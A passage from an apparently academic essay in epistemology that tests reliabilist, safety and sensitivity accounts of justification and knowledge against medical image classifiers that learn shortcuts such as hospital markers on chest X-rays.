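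A reliabilist's success rate, unlike an AUC, depends on the cut-off above which the output counts as "pneumonia". Zech and colleagues chose cut-offs that would catch 95 percent of cases, as a screening programme might. On the pooled scans, the jointly trained network was right 27.9 percent of the time when it flagged a patient and 99.2 percent when it cleared one. At the NIH alone, only 1.5 percent of the patients it flagged had pneumonia. A doctor there who believed only the all-clears would almost always be right, mainly because so few patients were ill. There is some uncertainty in these figures because Mount Sinai's labels counted a scan as positive if the radiologist's report merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

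### The generality problem

Goldman had already noticed that any belief-forming event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman turned this into an objection to the whole theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is one near the house. The process in her eyes and brain is an instance of seeing, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People are fairly reliable at the first and usually unreliable at the last. Until reliabilists say which type has to be reliable, their theory implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified.

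Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution:

1. It must be principled. Philosophers can't choose a type case by case to suit their intuitions, just as nobody explains horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins and then looking at the winners to see which type was suitable.
2. The success rates of the chosen types must plausibly match how justified the resulting beliefs are.
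3. It must remain reliabilist in spirit. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would leave all the work to the notion of adequate evidence.

They looked for a solution in common sense, in science and in the context of conversation, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak". Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, though one with well-known problems.

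Reliabilists also have to say in which situations the chosen type of process must succeed. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's answer that a process is reliable if it would produce a high proportion of true beliefs across a wide range of situations like those people typically encounter.

Both difficulties arise for the marker rule from the two-hospital example, which answers "pneumonia" whenever a scan has the marker. Suppose a doctor believes its output, and nine scans in ten come from hospital A. The rule's overall accuracy is then

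0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865.

| Process the belief belongs to | Marker rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the output at A | 95% | 85% |
| Believing the output at B | 10% | 85% |
| Believing the output at either, nine scans in ten from A | 86.5% | 85% |
| Believing the output at A when marker and diagnosis agree | 100% | 85% |
| Believing the output at A when they disagree | 0% | 85% |

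In this mixture the marker rule is more accurate than the lung rule, although it is wrong about nine in ten patients at B. It remains more accurate as long as more than about 88 percent of the scans come from A. If A's share falls from 90 to 85 percent, the marker rule's accuracy drops to about 82 percent and the lung rule is better, even though neither the rules nor the individual scans have changed. The claim that the marker rule was never reliable is true of the second row and false of the first, so a reliabilist who makes it needs a reason for choosing the second row.

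### Dividing until only truth is left

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that statistics could make the choice. He begins with all the processes that solve the same information-processing problem by the same procedure in the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides this type wherever a division changes the success rate. A feature F is relevant to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

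Under Beebe's rule, the type that counts is the broadest one that contains the belief and can't be divided further by any feature that changes the success rate. Good light changes the success rate of seeing, so seeing in good light and seeing in bad light are separate types. Beebe assumes that the day of the week makes no difference, so seeing on Wednesdays is not a separate type.

This looks promising for the marker rule, because it would put hospitals A and B into different types. But it would also divide the scans within a hospital. The rule is right 95 percent of the time at A, but that becomes 100 percent for scans where the marker agrees with the diagnosis and 0 percent for the rest.

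Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the same thing happens to every process. Any type T that yields both true and false beliefs can be divided into T+, the cases that yielded a true belief, and T−, the cases that yielded a false one. T+ has a success rate of 1 and T− a rate of 0, so this division changes the success rate, and Beebe's rule cannot select T. If the rule selects any type at all, that type is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false, so a belief formed by wishful thinking would be justified if it happened to be true.

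A coarser test for relevance does not prevent the collapse. Dutant and Olsson consider counting only divisions that move the success rate across a threshold for reliability, and then only those that change it by some minimum amount. The collapse still occurs in the first version, and it occurs in the second if the minimum is less than one half.

A better repair uses a restriction from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe had drawn on. It rules out divisions that can be made only by referring to the outcome, such as "marker and diagnosis agree". Dutant and Olsson reply with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is bad, but it is often right where there are maples nearby. The division "near maple trees" can be made without referring to whether his belief is true, so Salmon's restriction permits it, and the man's belief counts as reliably formed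 because of where he happens to be standing. "At hospital A" is a division of the same kind.

Other permitted divisions split the scans more finely. At A, the marker rule is right about 99 percent of the time when the lung sign agrees with the marker and about 77 percent of the time when it does not. Blood tests, or the patient's condition a week later, would divide the scans again. With enough such facts, the success rate in each group would approach either 100 or 0 percent, even though the diagnosis itself was never used to divide the scans.

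Beebe's rule can also fail to select a single type. Suppose a model makes mistakes only on scans that are both blurred and unmarked. A sharp, marked scan then belongs to two groups, the sharp scans and the marked scans. The model is always right about both groups, and neither contains the other, so there may be no single broadest type if only simple divisions count. Dutant and Olsson consider restricting the types to natural kinds, but each science has its own kinds, and it isn't obvious which science's kinds to use.

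### Believing what the model says

Most other proposals define the process by what happens in the believer's mind. For a doctor who has only the model's output to go on, that process is roughly the same under all of them, namely believing the output.

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type of process is forming a belief with a certain content on the basis of certain evidence. The doctor's evidence is the model's output, "pneumonia", which is the same at A and at B. If she also takes into account that she is at A, her process belongs to a narrower type. Two doctors who read the same output at A could therefore differ in how justified they are if only one of them takes being at A into account, although neither knows about the marker.

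Jack Lyons argued in 2019 that two events belong to the same type if they follow the same steps with the same parameter values. A parameter has to make a systematic difference to the processing, and an effect on accuracy alone is not enough. The model runs the same calculation on every scan. The marker may determine whether the doctor's belief is true, but she reads the word on the screen in the same way with or without it.

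Martin Jönsson and Erik Olsson start from how people ordinarily describe belief formation. Jönsson found in experiments that people largely agree on simple verbs such as "seeing" and "hearing". In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016), Olsson explains this with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research on categories. People tend to call an object a chair, because "furniture" tells them almost nothing about it and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". He likewise expects people to describe someone as seeing a tree and to agree on how reliable that is. Someone who watched the doctor would probably say that she believed the computer.

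Goldman objected that describing a process more narrowly can change whether it counts as reliable. Seeing is reliable, but seeing somebody who is partly hidden may not be, and seeing somebody when only their legs are hidden is reliable again. The same can happen with believing the model. Believing it is less reliable at a hospital that is new to the model, but reliable again if the new hospital uses markers exactly as hospital A does.

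Jönsson's version has another difficulty with classifiers. On his account, a belief is justified relative to the person judging it, to a degree that depends on how reliable that person thinks the process is. An administrator who has read only the test report from A would be right to call the doctor's belief justified, and a radiologist who knows about the markers would be right to call it unjustified. This may well describe how people talk, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor should listen to the administrator or the radiologist.

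### Counting only the cases nearby

If the process is as broad as "believing the model's output", its reliability depends on which cases are counted. They cannot include every possible input, because then no classifier would be reliable and nobody would ever have got a justified belief from one. An image classifier will assign some label to a picture of pure static, and slight changes to a photograph of a yellow bus can make a classifier label it an ostrich. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a vision model on familiar vehicles in unusual poses and found that it misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses.

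A proposal from 2023 keeps the broad process but counts only some of its cases. It restricts them in two ways:

- The content must be similar. If the doctor believes that her patient has pneumonia, the range contains cases in which the model says "pneumonia" and cases in which it should have said so.
- The input must be similar to the actual one. It should differ only by plausible changes, so a face may have a different nose but not a third eye.

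The success rate over this range must also be no accident, and the range can't be chosen to fit the cases that the process gets right. Lyons gives the example of a person who multiplies by adding, which works for 2 × 2. A range containing only that problem would make the method look perfectly reliable, so the range has to be reasonably large and include cases based on similarity alone.

One case that supports the proposal is a set of classifiers that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They were about 99 percent accurate for white men but as low as 65.3 percent accurate for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group. An average over everybody would hide this difference. Under the local measure, a user's belief about a white man's photograph is justified and a belief about a darker-skinned woman's is not, although the user does the same thing in both cases.

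Not everyone will accept the premise that people get justified beliefs from well-tested classifiers. An explanationist can agree that the range must be narrow if these beliefs are justified, but deny that they are justified.

The restriction on content can change which model is more reliable. Suppose there are 2,000 scans, 1,800 from A and 200 from B. The marker rule answers "pneumonia" 1,100 times, is right 875 of those times, and misses 45 patients with pneumonia. The lung rule answers "pneumonia" 944 times, is right 782 of those times, and misses 138. The marker rule is right more often across all the scans (86.5% against 85%), but the lung rule is right more often when only "pneumonia" answers are counted (83% against 80%).

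| Cases counted | Marker rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 86.5% | 85% |
| "Pneumonia" outputs | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| "Pneumonia" outputs and missed cases of pneumonia | 76.4% | 72.3% |

The 2023 proposal counts the cases in the last row, which puts the marker rule ahead. If only scans from B are counted, the marker rule's success rate falls to 10 percent. But the lung rule does badly there too. Of the 44 patients it flags, only 17 are ill, because healthy patients are so common that false alarms outnumber real cases. A doctor at B who believes the lung rule's "pneumonia" outputs is wrong more often than right, so a rule can use the target feature without making beliefs based on each kind of output reliable.

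### Which scans are similar?

Two scans can be similar in many respects, and a similarity measure will expose a shortcut only if the range it produces includes scans on which the shortcut fails. One measure adds up the differences between two images pixel by pixel:

distance(x, x′) = sum over all pixels k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ,

where sₖ is how much pixel k usually varies. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. A marker 20 pixels square would cover less than 1 percent of such an image, so a copy with the marker painted out would usually be closer to the original than another patient's scan is. If the range contains every scan from A in two versions, one with the marker and one without, the marker rule is right about exactly half of them. The lung rule is still right about 85 percent.

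The same measure can miss a larger shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among patients on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent). Reversing black and white changes nearly every pixel, so X-rays of very similar lungs from different departments would be far apart. A range of nearby X-rays would therefore stay within one department and would not test whether the model's answer depended on which department's colours the image had.

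A developer could instead compare scans by the features a trained network extracts, which are unaffected by many irrelevant differences between pixels. But in Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital accounted for more of the variation in such features than pneumonia did. The scans nearest to one from Mount Sinai would tend to be other scans from Mount Sinai, so the developer would not detect the shortcut.

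Comparing scans by the condition of the lungs would work better, because the range would then include patients with similar lungs from hospitals with different markers, machines and archives. But this measure assumes that the lungs matter to the diagnosis and the markers do not. That assumption comes from medicine, so it doesn't obviously break Conee and Feldman's rule against covertly including an assessment of the evidence. But it means the choice of similarity measure can determine whether a model counts as reliable before anyone checks its mistakes.

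Whether the marker rule counts as reliable also depends on how the range weights plausible cases. An ill patient's scan without a marker is plausible at A, where 5 percent of ill patients' scans have none. If each case is weighted by how often it occurs at A, the marker rule's score returns to 95 percent. If rare cases count as much as common ones, the rule fails, but so may many good models that struggle with unusual patients.

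Some reliabilists welcome this freedom. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) states reliabilism in terms of whether similar beliefs are or would be true, and uses a flexible notion of similarity to explain how new evidence can remove a belief's justification. It concedes that this approach gives too much justification to someone who learns of excellent evidence for an otherwise unjustified belief but ignores that evidence. A flexible notion of similarity can also give the right verdict about the marker rule, but only after someone has decided what the right verdict is. Conee and Feldman's first condition was meant to prevent this.

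### The yellow barns

Philosophers have long discussed a driver who points to a real barn in an area full of convincing barn façades. Many hold that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have pointed to a façade. But the philosopher David Rose, in a summary of a talk, reports that study participants overwhelmingly say that the person in such a case does know.

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, use a version of the barn-façade case to argue against local measures of reliability. In their countryside, all the real barns are yellow, no other buildings are yellow, and there are many barn façades in other colours. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. In this area she is always right. Athena has years of experience with barns and recognizes them by their general appearance, so the façades keep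 fooling her. Fortuna's method is the reliable one locally, but Athena seems to be the one with justified beliefs. Henderson and Horgan conclude that justification requires a process that is reliable across a wide range of possible worlds, which they call transglobal reliability.

In *Against transglobal reliabilism*, Graham (2014) objects that ordinary perception would fail this test. Some birds find mates by beak colour, which works where those birds live but would fail in many other places. He thinks Fortuna's fault is that she is reliable by sheer luck, so it is enough to require that reliability not be accidental. Athena's method meets this requirement because its success under normal conditions is not an accident.

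Graham's requirement rules out Fortuna but not a classifier trained at A, at least when the classifier is used at A. Fortuna closely resembles the marker rule, since she uses a superficial feature that happens to work where she is and would mislead her in the next county. But she settled on yellow after seeing one barn. The classifier relies on the marker because the marker predicted the diagnosis in thousands of scans, and it did so because radiographers put it on patients who looked seriously ill. The classifier's success at A is therefore not a coincidence. The requirement would rule out the same classifier at a hospital that marked its ill patients for some unrelated reason.

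In earlier work Graham tied normal conditions to the circumstances in which a process acquired its function, by natural selection or by learning. For a classifier, that would most naturally mean conditions like those in its training data. But training data often leave out ordinary cases. For example, developers discovered that a few strips of tape on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The designers' intentions are no better a guide to normal conditions, because designers can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

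### Naming the patients in advance

Classifiers allow a solution that eyesight does not, because their developers can state the deployment population, meaning the cases on which people will use the model, and measure how often the model is right about them. A statement such as "adults X-rayed on the wards of hospital A this year" gives the process a definite range without referring to evidence or justification. Developers fix this range before anyone knows which outputs are correct. This approach satisfies Conee and Feldman's first and third conditions about as well as any philosophical proposal does.

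Their second condition is harder to satisfy. If the stated population is nine parts A to one part B, every belief based on the marker rule has a success rate of 86.5 percent, even when the believer is a doctor at B and the rule is probably wrong about the patient. A developer can also improve a score by choosing the population. The jointly trained network's AUC of 0.931 on pooled scans was far higher than its score at either hospital, and the pooled population was a real set of patients.

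Stating the hospital is an obvious improvement, since every doctor knows which hospital she is in and can use the figure for B when she is at B. More generally, a population should be narrowed at least by the distinctions that users can already make and that are known to affect accuracy. But the departments at Mount Sinai differed in ways that affected a network's predictions, and the researchers noticed these differences only when they went through the images by hand. Accuracy can also differ between treated and untreated patients. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A model that detects the tubes could be accurate overall for the patients X-rayed at a hospital but miss collapsed lungs in the untreated patients in its emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

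The population also changes over time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that choosing a process type doesn't settle the period over which the process has to be successful, and that this is a separate problem. Suppose the marker rule has run at A for ten months with 95 percent accuracy, and the radiographers then start to mark every scan. Half the patients at A have pneumonia, so the rule's accuracy falls to 50 percent. If the number of scans is the same each month, its overall accuracy is still 91 percent a month later, and takes three months to fall below the lung rule's 85 percent. Frise distinguishes a process's record to date from its success around a given time, and finds faults in both as general accounts of reliability. The recent figure is the useful one for a doctor deciding whether to believe today's output, but a hospital has to keep checking diagnoses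 to obtain it.

Stating the population therefore solves the practical part of the generality problem. A hospital then knows which success rate to measure, and a doctor can tell when she has moved outside the range of the test. This leaves open how finely to divide the population, which depends on what people know about the hospital, its machines and its patients.

If a doctor works only at A and the radiographers keep their habits that year, the marker rule is right for 95 percent of the patients she sees. A reliabilist who accepts those patients as the relevant population cannot say that the model was unreliable. He has to either accept that her belief is justified or look for a fault that the success rate doesn't measure, for example, that the belief could easily have been false.

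## Safety, sensitivity and luck

A reliabilist can admit that the marker rule is reliable at hospital A and still say what is wrong with relying on it. The doctor's beliefs, they can reply, are justified but true by luck, and so are not knowledge. A theory of justification then doesn't have to explain the fault. This reply needs an account of the kind of luck that rules out knowledge, and it works only if people who rely on shortcuts are lucky in that way.

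### The stopped clock

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good reason to trust the clock, and her belief is true, but she does not know the time.

Luck in getting evidence need not prevent knowledge. For example, a person can learn something from a conversation she happens to overhear. The person with the clock had ordinary evidence but was lucky that it led her to a true belief, a kind of luck epistemologists call veritic luck.

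Duncan Pritchard analysed luck in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. In his 2005 account, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her and happens in the actual world, but does not happen in a wide class of nearby worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. If a sniper's bullet misses a man's head by a centimetre, he is lucky to be alive, because it kills him in many nearby worlds. He is less lucky if it misses by a metre. Likewise, a belief is true by veritic luck if it is true in the actual world but false in nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

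### Two conditions on knowledge

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows p by a method M only if she would not have believed p by that method had p been false. This is the sensitivity condition. Leaving out the method, epistemologists write it as

¬p □→ ¬B(p),

where ¬ means "not", B(p) means that she believes p, and the box-arrow means "if the left side were true, the right side would be too". To apply it, one looks at the closest possible world in which p is false. The person with the clock fails the test. If it had not been noon when she looked, the clock would still have read noon and she would have believed it.

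Ernest Sosa's safety condition turns the formula round:

B(p) □→ p.

Sosa takes safety to require that p is true in every close world in which she believes it by the same method. Timothy Williamson says that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and he too allows no false belief in any close world. Pritchard is more lenient, requiring the belief to be true in all the very close worlds where she forms it in the same way, and in most of the other nearby ones. The belief about the clock is unsafe on all three versions, since she could easily have looked a few minutes earlier.

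The two formulas are not equivalent, even though each is the other with its halves swapped and negated. When a statement is about what would have happened, changing it in this way can turn a truth into a falsehood. In David Lewis's example, Olga goes to a party and Boris does not. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But Boris may have stayed at home to avoid her, in which case he would have gone if she had stayed away.

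A belief can therefore be safe without being sensitive. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, discusses Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed. Moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement, and he seems to know this. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. It may still be safe, because bags hardly ever snag. Trust in a model with a long record of success has a similar basis, and a strict sensitivity condition would make it hard to get knowledge from such a record.

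Nozick included the method in his sensitivity condition because of a case in which a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was well, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him, and what she would have believed by another method seems irrelevant. Zhao shows that it matters where the method enters the condition. One version uses the closest world in which the grandson is ill and she looks at him. The other uses the closest world in which he is ill, whether or not she looks at him, and counts her belief as sensitive if she does not believe by looking that he is well. If her eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one, she rightly fails the first version, but she passes the second merely because the family would have kept him away.

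### The Blue Bus

In a much-discussed hypothetical lawsuit, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the city's buses. A court that blamed the company in every such case would be right about four times in five, but it does not seem to know that a Blue Bus caused this crash. Its belief is insensitive, because the court would have the same evidence and still blame the company if a rival's bus had caused the crash. The belief is also unsafe, because a rival's bus could easily have been responsible.

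In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) thinks that some beliefs based on models are more like this one than like the belief about the clock. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, and the person was unlucky to look at a broken one. But when a model uses the wrong feature, the process that produces the belief itself depends on luck. A model can also be accurate because of background statistics, without its outputs being connected to the patient. If a disease is rare, for example, a program that calls everybody healthy will usually be right.

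That program closely parallels the Blue Bus evidence, because nothing about the patient affects its output. The output of a model that responds to a marker does vary between patients, but whether it varies with the disease depends on how the marker gets onto the scan.

### From the wrong feature to an unsafe belief

Vandenburgh argues that a model can be reliable and still fail to give its users safe beliefs. A belief based on the model's output is safe only if it is true in similar situations where the model gives the same output. Suppose a diagnostic model responds to a feature that has no bearing on the disease. In some similar situation, the feature is present and the output is the same, but the disease is absent. The user would then believe something false, so her actual belief is unsafe even if it is true.

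One of Vandenburgh's examples is a model that correctly identifies a gull on water but would also call a warbler on the same water a gull. The model could be very accurate in practice, because gulls are usually near water and warblers usually are not. He says its success rate would not reveal the fault, because the fault appears in cases that users may never encounter.

The argument depends on whether those cases are similar to the actual one. To place the warbler on water, Vandenburgh assumes that bird and background vary independently. He acknowledges that in nature they do not, and defends the assumption by suggesting, for example, that somebody could change either one separately. But the safety condition concerns what could easily have happened. Someone photographing birds far out at sea could easily have photographed another gull, and would hardly ever have found a warbler. Her belief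 that the model has identified a gull correctly may therefore be safe, even though the model used only the water to identify it.

Vandenburgh's account of nearness strengthens this worry. He suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. He imagines a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid-19. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because a patient with Covid-19 could easily have had SARS instead. He compares this case to that of the driver among the barn façades.

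By this measure, beliefs based on the marker are safer at hospital A than beliefs based on the lungs. A patient there with the marker has a 5 percent chance of not having pneumonia, and a patient with the lung sign has a 15 percent chance. If the threshold is 10 percent, the doctor's belief is safe when the model uses the marker and unsafe when it uses the lungs. If the threshold is 1 percent, both beliefs are unsafe. No threshold makes only the marker-based belief unsafe at A, which is the verdict critics of shortcuts want.

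The result also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. The 5 percent chance that a marked patient does not have pneumonia could consist of ten chances of half a percent each, for heart failure, a blood clot and eight other conditions. None of these would reach a threshold of 1 percent. This is a version of the generality problem, and Williamson accepts that safety faces it too. He distinguishes methods very finely. For example, he counts inferring from a ring that one woman is married as a different method from inferring it about another, when only the first woman reliably wears hers. Reading the marker at A and reading it at a hospital that marks everybody would presumably also be different methods, so errors at the second hospital would not make beliefs at A unsafe.

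Philosophers also disagree about how much possible error makes a belief lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* contrasts two definitions. According to Mark Heller, a true belief is lucky if it is false in at least one of the worlds that the context makes relevant. Pritchard's 2005 definition requires it to be false in a majority of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. If nearby worlds contain marked patients in the proportions found at A, the doctor's belief is lucky by Heller's definition but not by Pritchard's.

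### Distance between images and distance between worlds

Vandenburgh gives two cases in which measuring how near a possible situation is by comparing images would mislead a developer. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, very little about the world would have been different, but nearly every part of her X-ray would have fallen on different pixels. In the other case, somebody breaks into a hospital's records and alters a healthy patient's X-ray until it exactly matches that of a patient with Covid-19. The distance between the two images is then zero, but a great deal would have to change for an ordinary patient's X-ray to be altered in this way.

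When a developer paints out a marker and the model's answer changes, she learns that the model responds to the marker, but not yet whether anyone's belief was unsafe. If radiographers attach the markers by hand and sometimes forget, an unmarked scan of the same patient is a nearby possibility. But if the scanner prints the marker automatically and nobody can switch it off, the altered image may show a scan that could not easily have occurred.

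For the same reason, Vandenburgh holds that a belief can be safe even if somebody could trick the model. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but people can be tricked too, such as by mules painted to look like zebras. The mere possibility of such a trick does not stop a visitor to an ordinary zoo from knowing she is looking at a zebra, but tricks do make beliefs unsafe in places where somebody is likely to try them.

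A model can also use an irrelevant feature without ever being wrong. In Vandenburgh's example, the inputs x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the model has to say which value x has. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The answer matches x in every row, so beliefs based on it are safe. But y affects the calculation, and an explanation method might reasonably report that both features mattered when both are 1. A model that calculates x + 0.6y with the same cut-off wrongly answers 1 when x is 0 and y is 1. Both models use the same features, so to tell them apart, a developer has to check whether y can produce the answer 1 without x.

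The medical counterpart of the first formula is a model that becomes more confident when it detects the marker but never answers "pneumonia" unless it also detects signs in the lungs. Safety gives no reason to object to this use of the marker. Anyone who objects needs to judge features by more than the errors they could cause.

### One patient, two causal stories

In two hypothetical cases, a patient named Maria has pneumonia. Her scan carries a marker, the model responds only to the marker and answers "pneumonia", and her doctor believes the diagnosis. The cases differ in where the marker came from.

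In the first case, the hospital has two scanners, and only one of them prints the marker. Nurses send patients who look seriously ill to that scanner. Maria looked ill because she had pneumonia. Without it, she would have looked well enough to be sent to the other scanner, her scan would have had no marker, and the model would have answered "healthy". The doctor's belief is therefore sensitive. The disease affected the output through the nurses' judgement, even though the model used nothing in the picture of her lungs.

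In the second story, the hospital's only scanner prints the marker on every scan. The model learned to use the marker because the developers took their pneumonia cases from this hospital and their healthy cases from another that used no markers. If Maria had not had pneumonia, her scan would still have had the marker and the model would still have answered "pneumonia", so the belief is insensitive.

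The verdict on the first story is less secure than it looks because it depends on why Maria would have had an X-ray if she had not had pneumonia. If she had come for a routine check, the nurses would have sent her to the scanner that prints no marker. But if she also has a weak heart, the closest world in which she has an X-ray without pneumonia may be one in which heart failure has left her breathless. The nurses would then have sent her to the scanner that prints the marker, and the model would have been wrong. The doctor's belief could therefore be sensitive for one patient but not for another, even if their scans and diagnoses are identical.

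Zhao's distinction affects the second story. Suppose that Maria's scan is in the developers' test set, and that a developer believes the model's answer about it. The developers took only pneumonia cases from her hospital, so they would have left her scan out if she had been healthy. The belief passes the version of sensitivity that considers the closest world where she is healthy, because the model never reads her scan there. It fails the version that also requires the model to read her scan, because the model would still answer "pneumonia". Only the second version exposes the shortcut, and it also implies that Ernie doesn't know where his rubbish is.

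The doctor's belief also differs in safety between the two stories, but only under a broader definition of safety. If Maria's pneumonia is well advanced, she could not easily have been free of it that day. "Maria has pneumonia" is then true in all the nearby worlds, and the doctor's belief in it is safe in both stories, whatever the model responds to. In this sense, a belief in any sufficiently secure truth is safe, even if the person formed it by tossing a coin. Williamson's broader versions of safety avoid this by also counting false beliefs in other propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat draws "oranges are fruits" and believes something true, but the claim on the next card is that America is a province of Australia. Pat's first belief is unsafe because the same method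 could easily have led to a false one.

The two cases differ in how many other healthy patients would be misdiagnosed. If the scanner marks everybody, the next healthy patient will also be told that she has pneumonia, so the doctor's belief about Maria is unsafe. If nurses choose the scanner, a healthy patient is misdiagnosed only if she looks seriously ill. Suppose that happens with one marked patient in 20. On Williamson's view, the doctor's belief is unsafe if any of those errors is a close possibility, but Pritchard could call it safe if they are few and not too close.

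| Where the marker came from | Sensitive? | Safe, counting other patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses send sicker patients to the scanner that adds it | Yes, if Maria would have looked well without pneumonia | Depends on how much error is allowed |
| Pooled datasets, new patient at the marked hospital | No | No |
| Pooled datasets, scan from the test set | Depends on the version | Yes, if only pneumonia cases could easily have come from that hospital |

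The last row helps explain why a high test score is misleading. Every marked scan in the pool shows a patient with pneumonia, so a developer who accepts the model's output for one test scan would probably also have been right if she had been given a different one. With the same model and marker, her beliefs about the test scans can be safe even though a doctor's beliefs about new patients are not.

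Safety can also be the stricter condition, because worlds with a different past can count as close. In the encyclopedia's example, Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the staff could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked the same, she does not know that the shoes are red. Suppose the managers of the hospital with two scanners very nearly set both to print the marker last month. Had Maria been healthy, her scan would have been unmarked, so the belief that she has pneumonia is sensitive. But the belief is unsafe, because in the close world where both scanners print the marker, the model classifies healthy patients as having pneumonia.

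Luck therefore explains the problem well when the marker comes from pooled datasets, but poorly when nurses in effect put it there because the patient is ill. Some people will think the model is right for the wrong reason in both cases, so they must be objecting to more than veritic luck.

Widening safety is difficult because it requires specifying which other propositions count. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao argues that no proposal in the literature gives the right verdict in either of two cases, one of lucky belief and one of knowledge. For a medical model, the range might include the next patient, the next disease on the model's list, or every scan the hospital will ever take. Much the same question arose about justification for the 2023 proposal that counted only similar cases.

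### Luck from the doctor's point of view

Safety as Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard define it depends on what could easily have happened, whether or not the believer can tell. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) defend a condition that takes account of the believer's perspective. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but AI systems can malfunction, he cannot check whether the output is correct, and the stakes are high. They conclude that if his belief in the prediction is true, he is lucky that it is, and so he does not have knowledge.

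They support this with a version of safety called Safety*. They argue that, relative to the doctor's perspective, his belief could easily be false despite his evidence that the system is reliable. To see why such evidence might not be enough, suppose a study found that the system was right about 95 of 100 earlier patients. The doctor cannot tell from the study whether his own patient is like the 95 or the other five, and the screen would look the same either way. A larger study would give him a more precise success rate, but he still couldn't tell which group this patient resembles.

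This argument applies to accurate models generally. A system that uses the features an oncologist would choose can still malfunction, and a doctor who cannot see how it works is no better able to notice than if it used a shortcut. Safety* therefore does not explain why a shortcut is worse than a target feature. It supports explanationism more directly, since a doctor who could follow the system's reasoning might catch some of its errors.

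Safety* may also rule out too much knowledge. A doctor who reads a patient's potassium level on a laboratory report cannot confirm it by looking at the patient, laboratory machines break down, and a wrong value can kill. Most people would still say that she can know the potassium level. A defender of Safety* could reply that laboratories run samples with known values through their machines and repeat surprising results. But a hospital could do the same with a model, by feeding it scans with confirmed diagnoses every morning. Those checks would reveal some malfunctions without showing anyone how the model reaches its outputs.

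Williamson and Pritchard would have reason to resist the appeal to perspective, because both deny that a person must be able to tell which method she is using. Pritchard points out that people make mistakes about their own methods, and that a belief's safety should depend on the method they actually used. The appeal to stakes doesn't fit process reliabilism either. A process is right equally often whether its user is choosing a treatment or settling a bet, so reliability alone cannot explain why the doctor would know less when more depends on the answer.

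### A lottery that could not easily have gone otherwise

Safety is popular partly because it offers a simple explanation of lottery cases. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, yet most epistemologists deny that she knows this before the draw. According to the safety condition, she doesn't know because her belief could easily have been false. Although a win was improbable, it required only a slightly different tumble of the balls.

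Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, describes a lottery designed to defeat this explanation. A federation of planets holds a draw every five thousand years, and each planet supplies one digit of the winning number by some enormous and slow process. One planet lets fungus grow across platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch looks like a digit. Annie works out that her chance of winning is close to zero and correctly believes that her ticket has lost. Her ticket would have won only if an astronomical number of planetary events had gone differently, so the world in which it wins is very far away and her belief is safe. But she seems to know no more than the holder of an ordinary lottery ticket. Ochoa concludes that either veritic luck is something other than unsafe true belief, or beliefs about losing tickets are not lucky.

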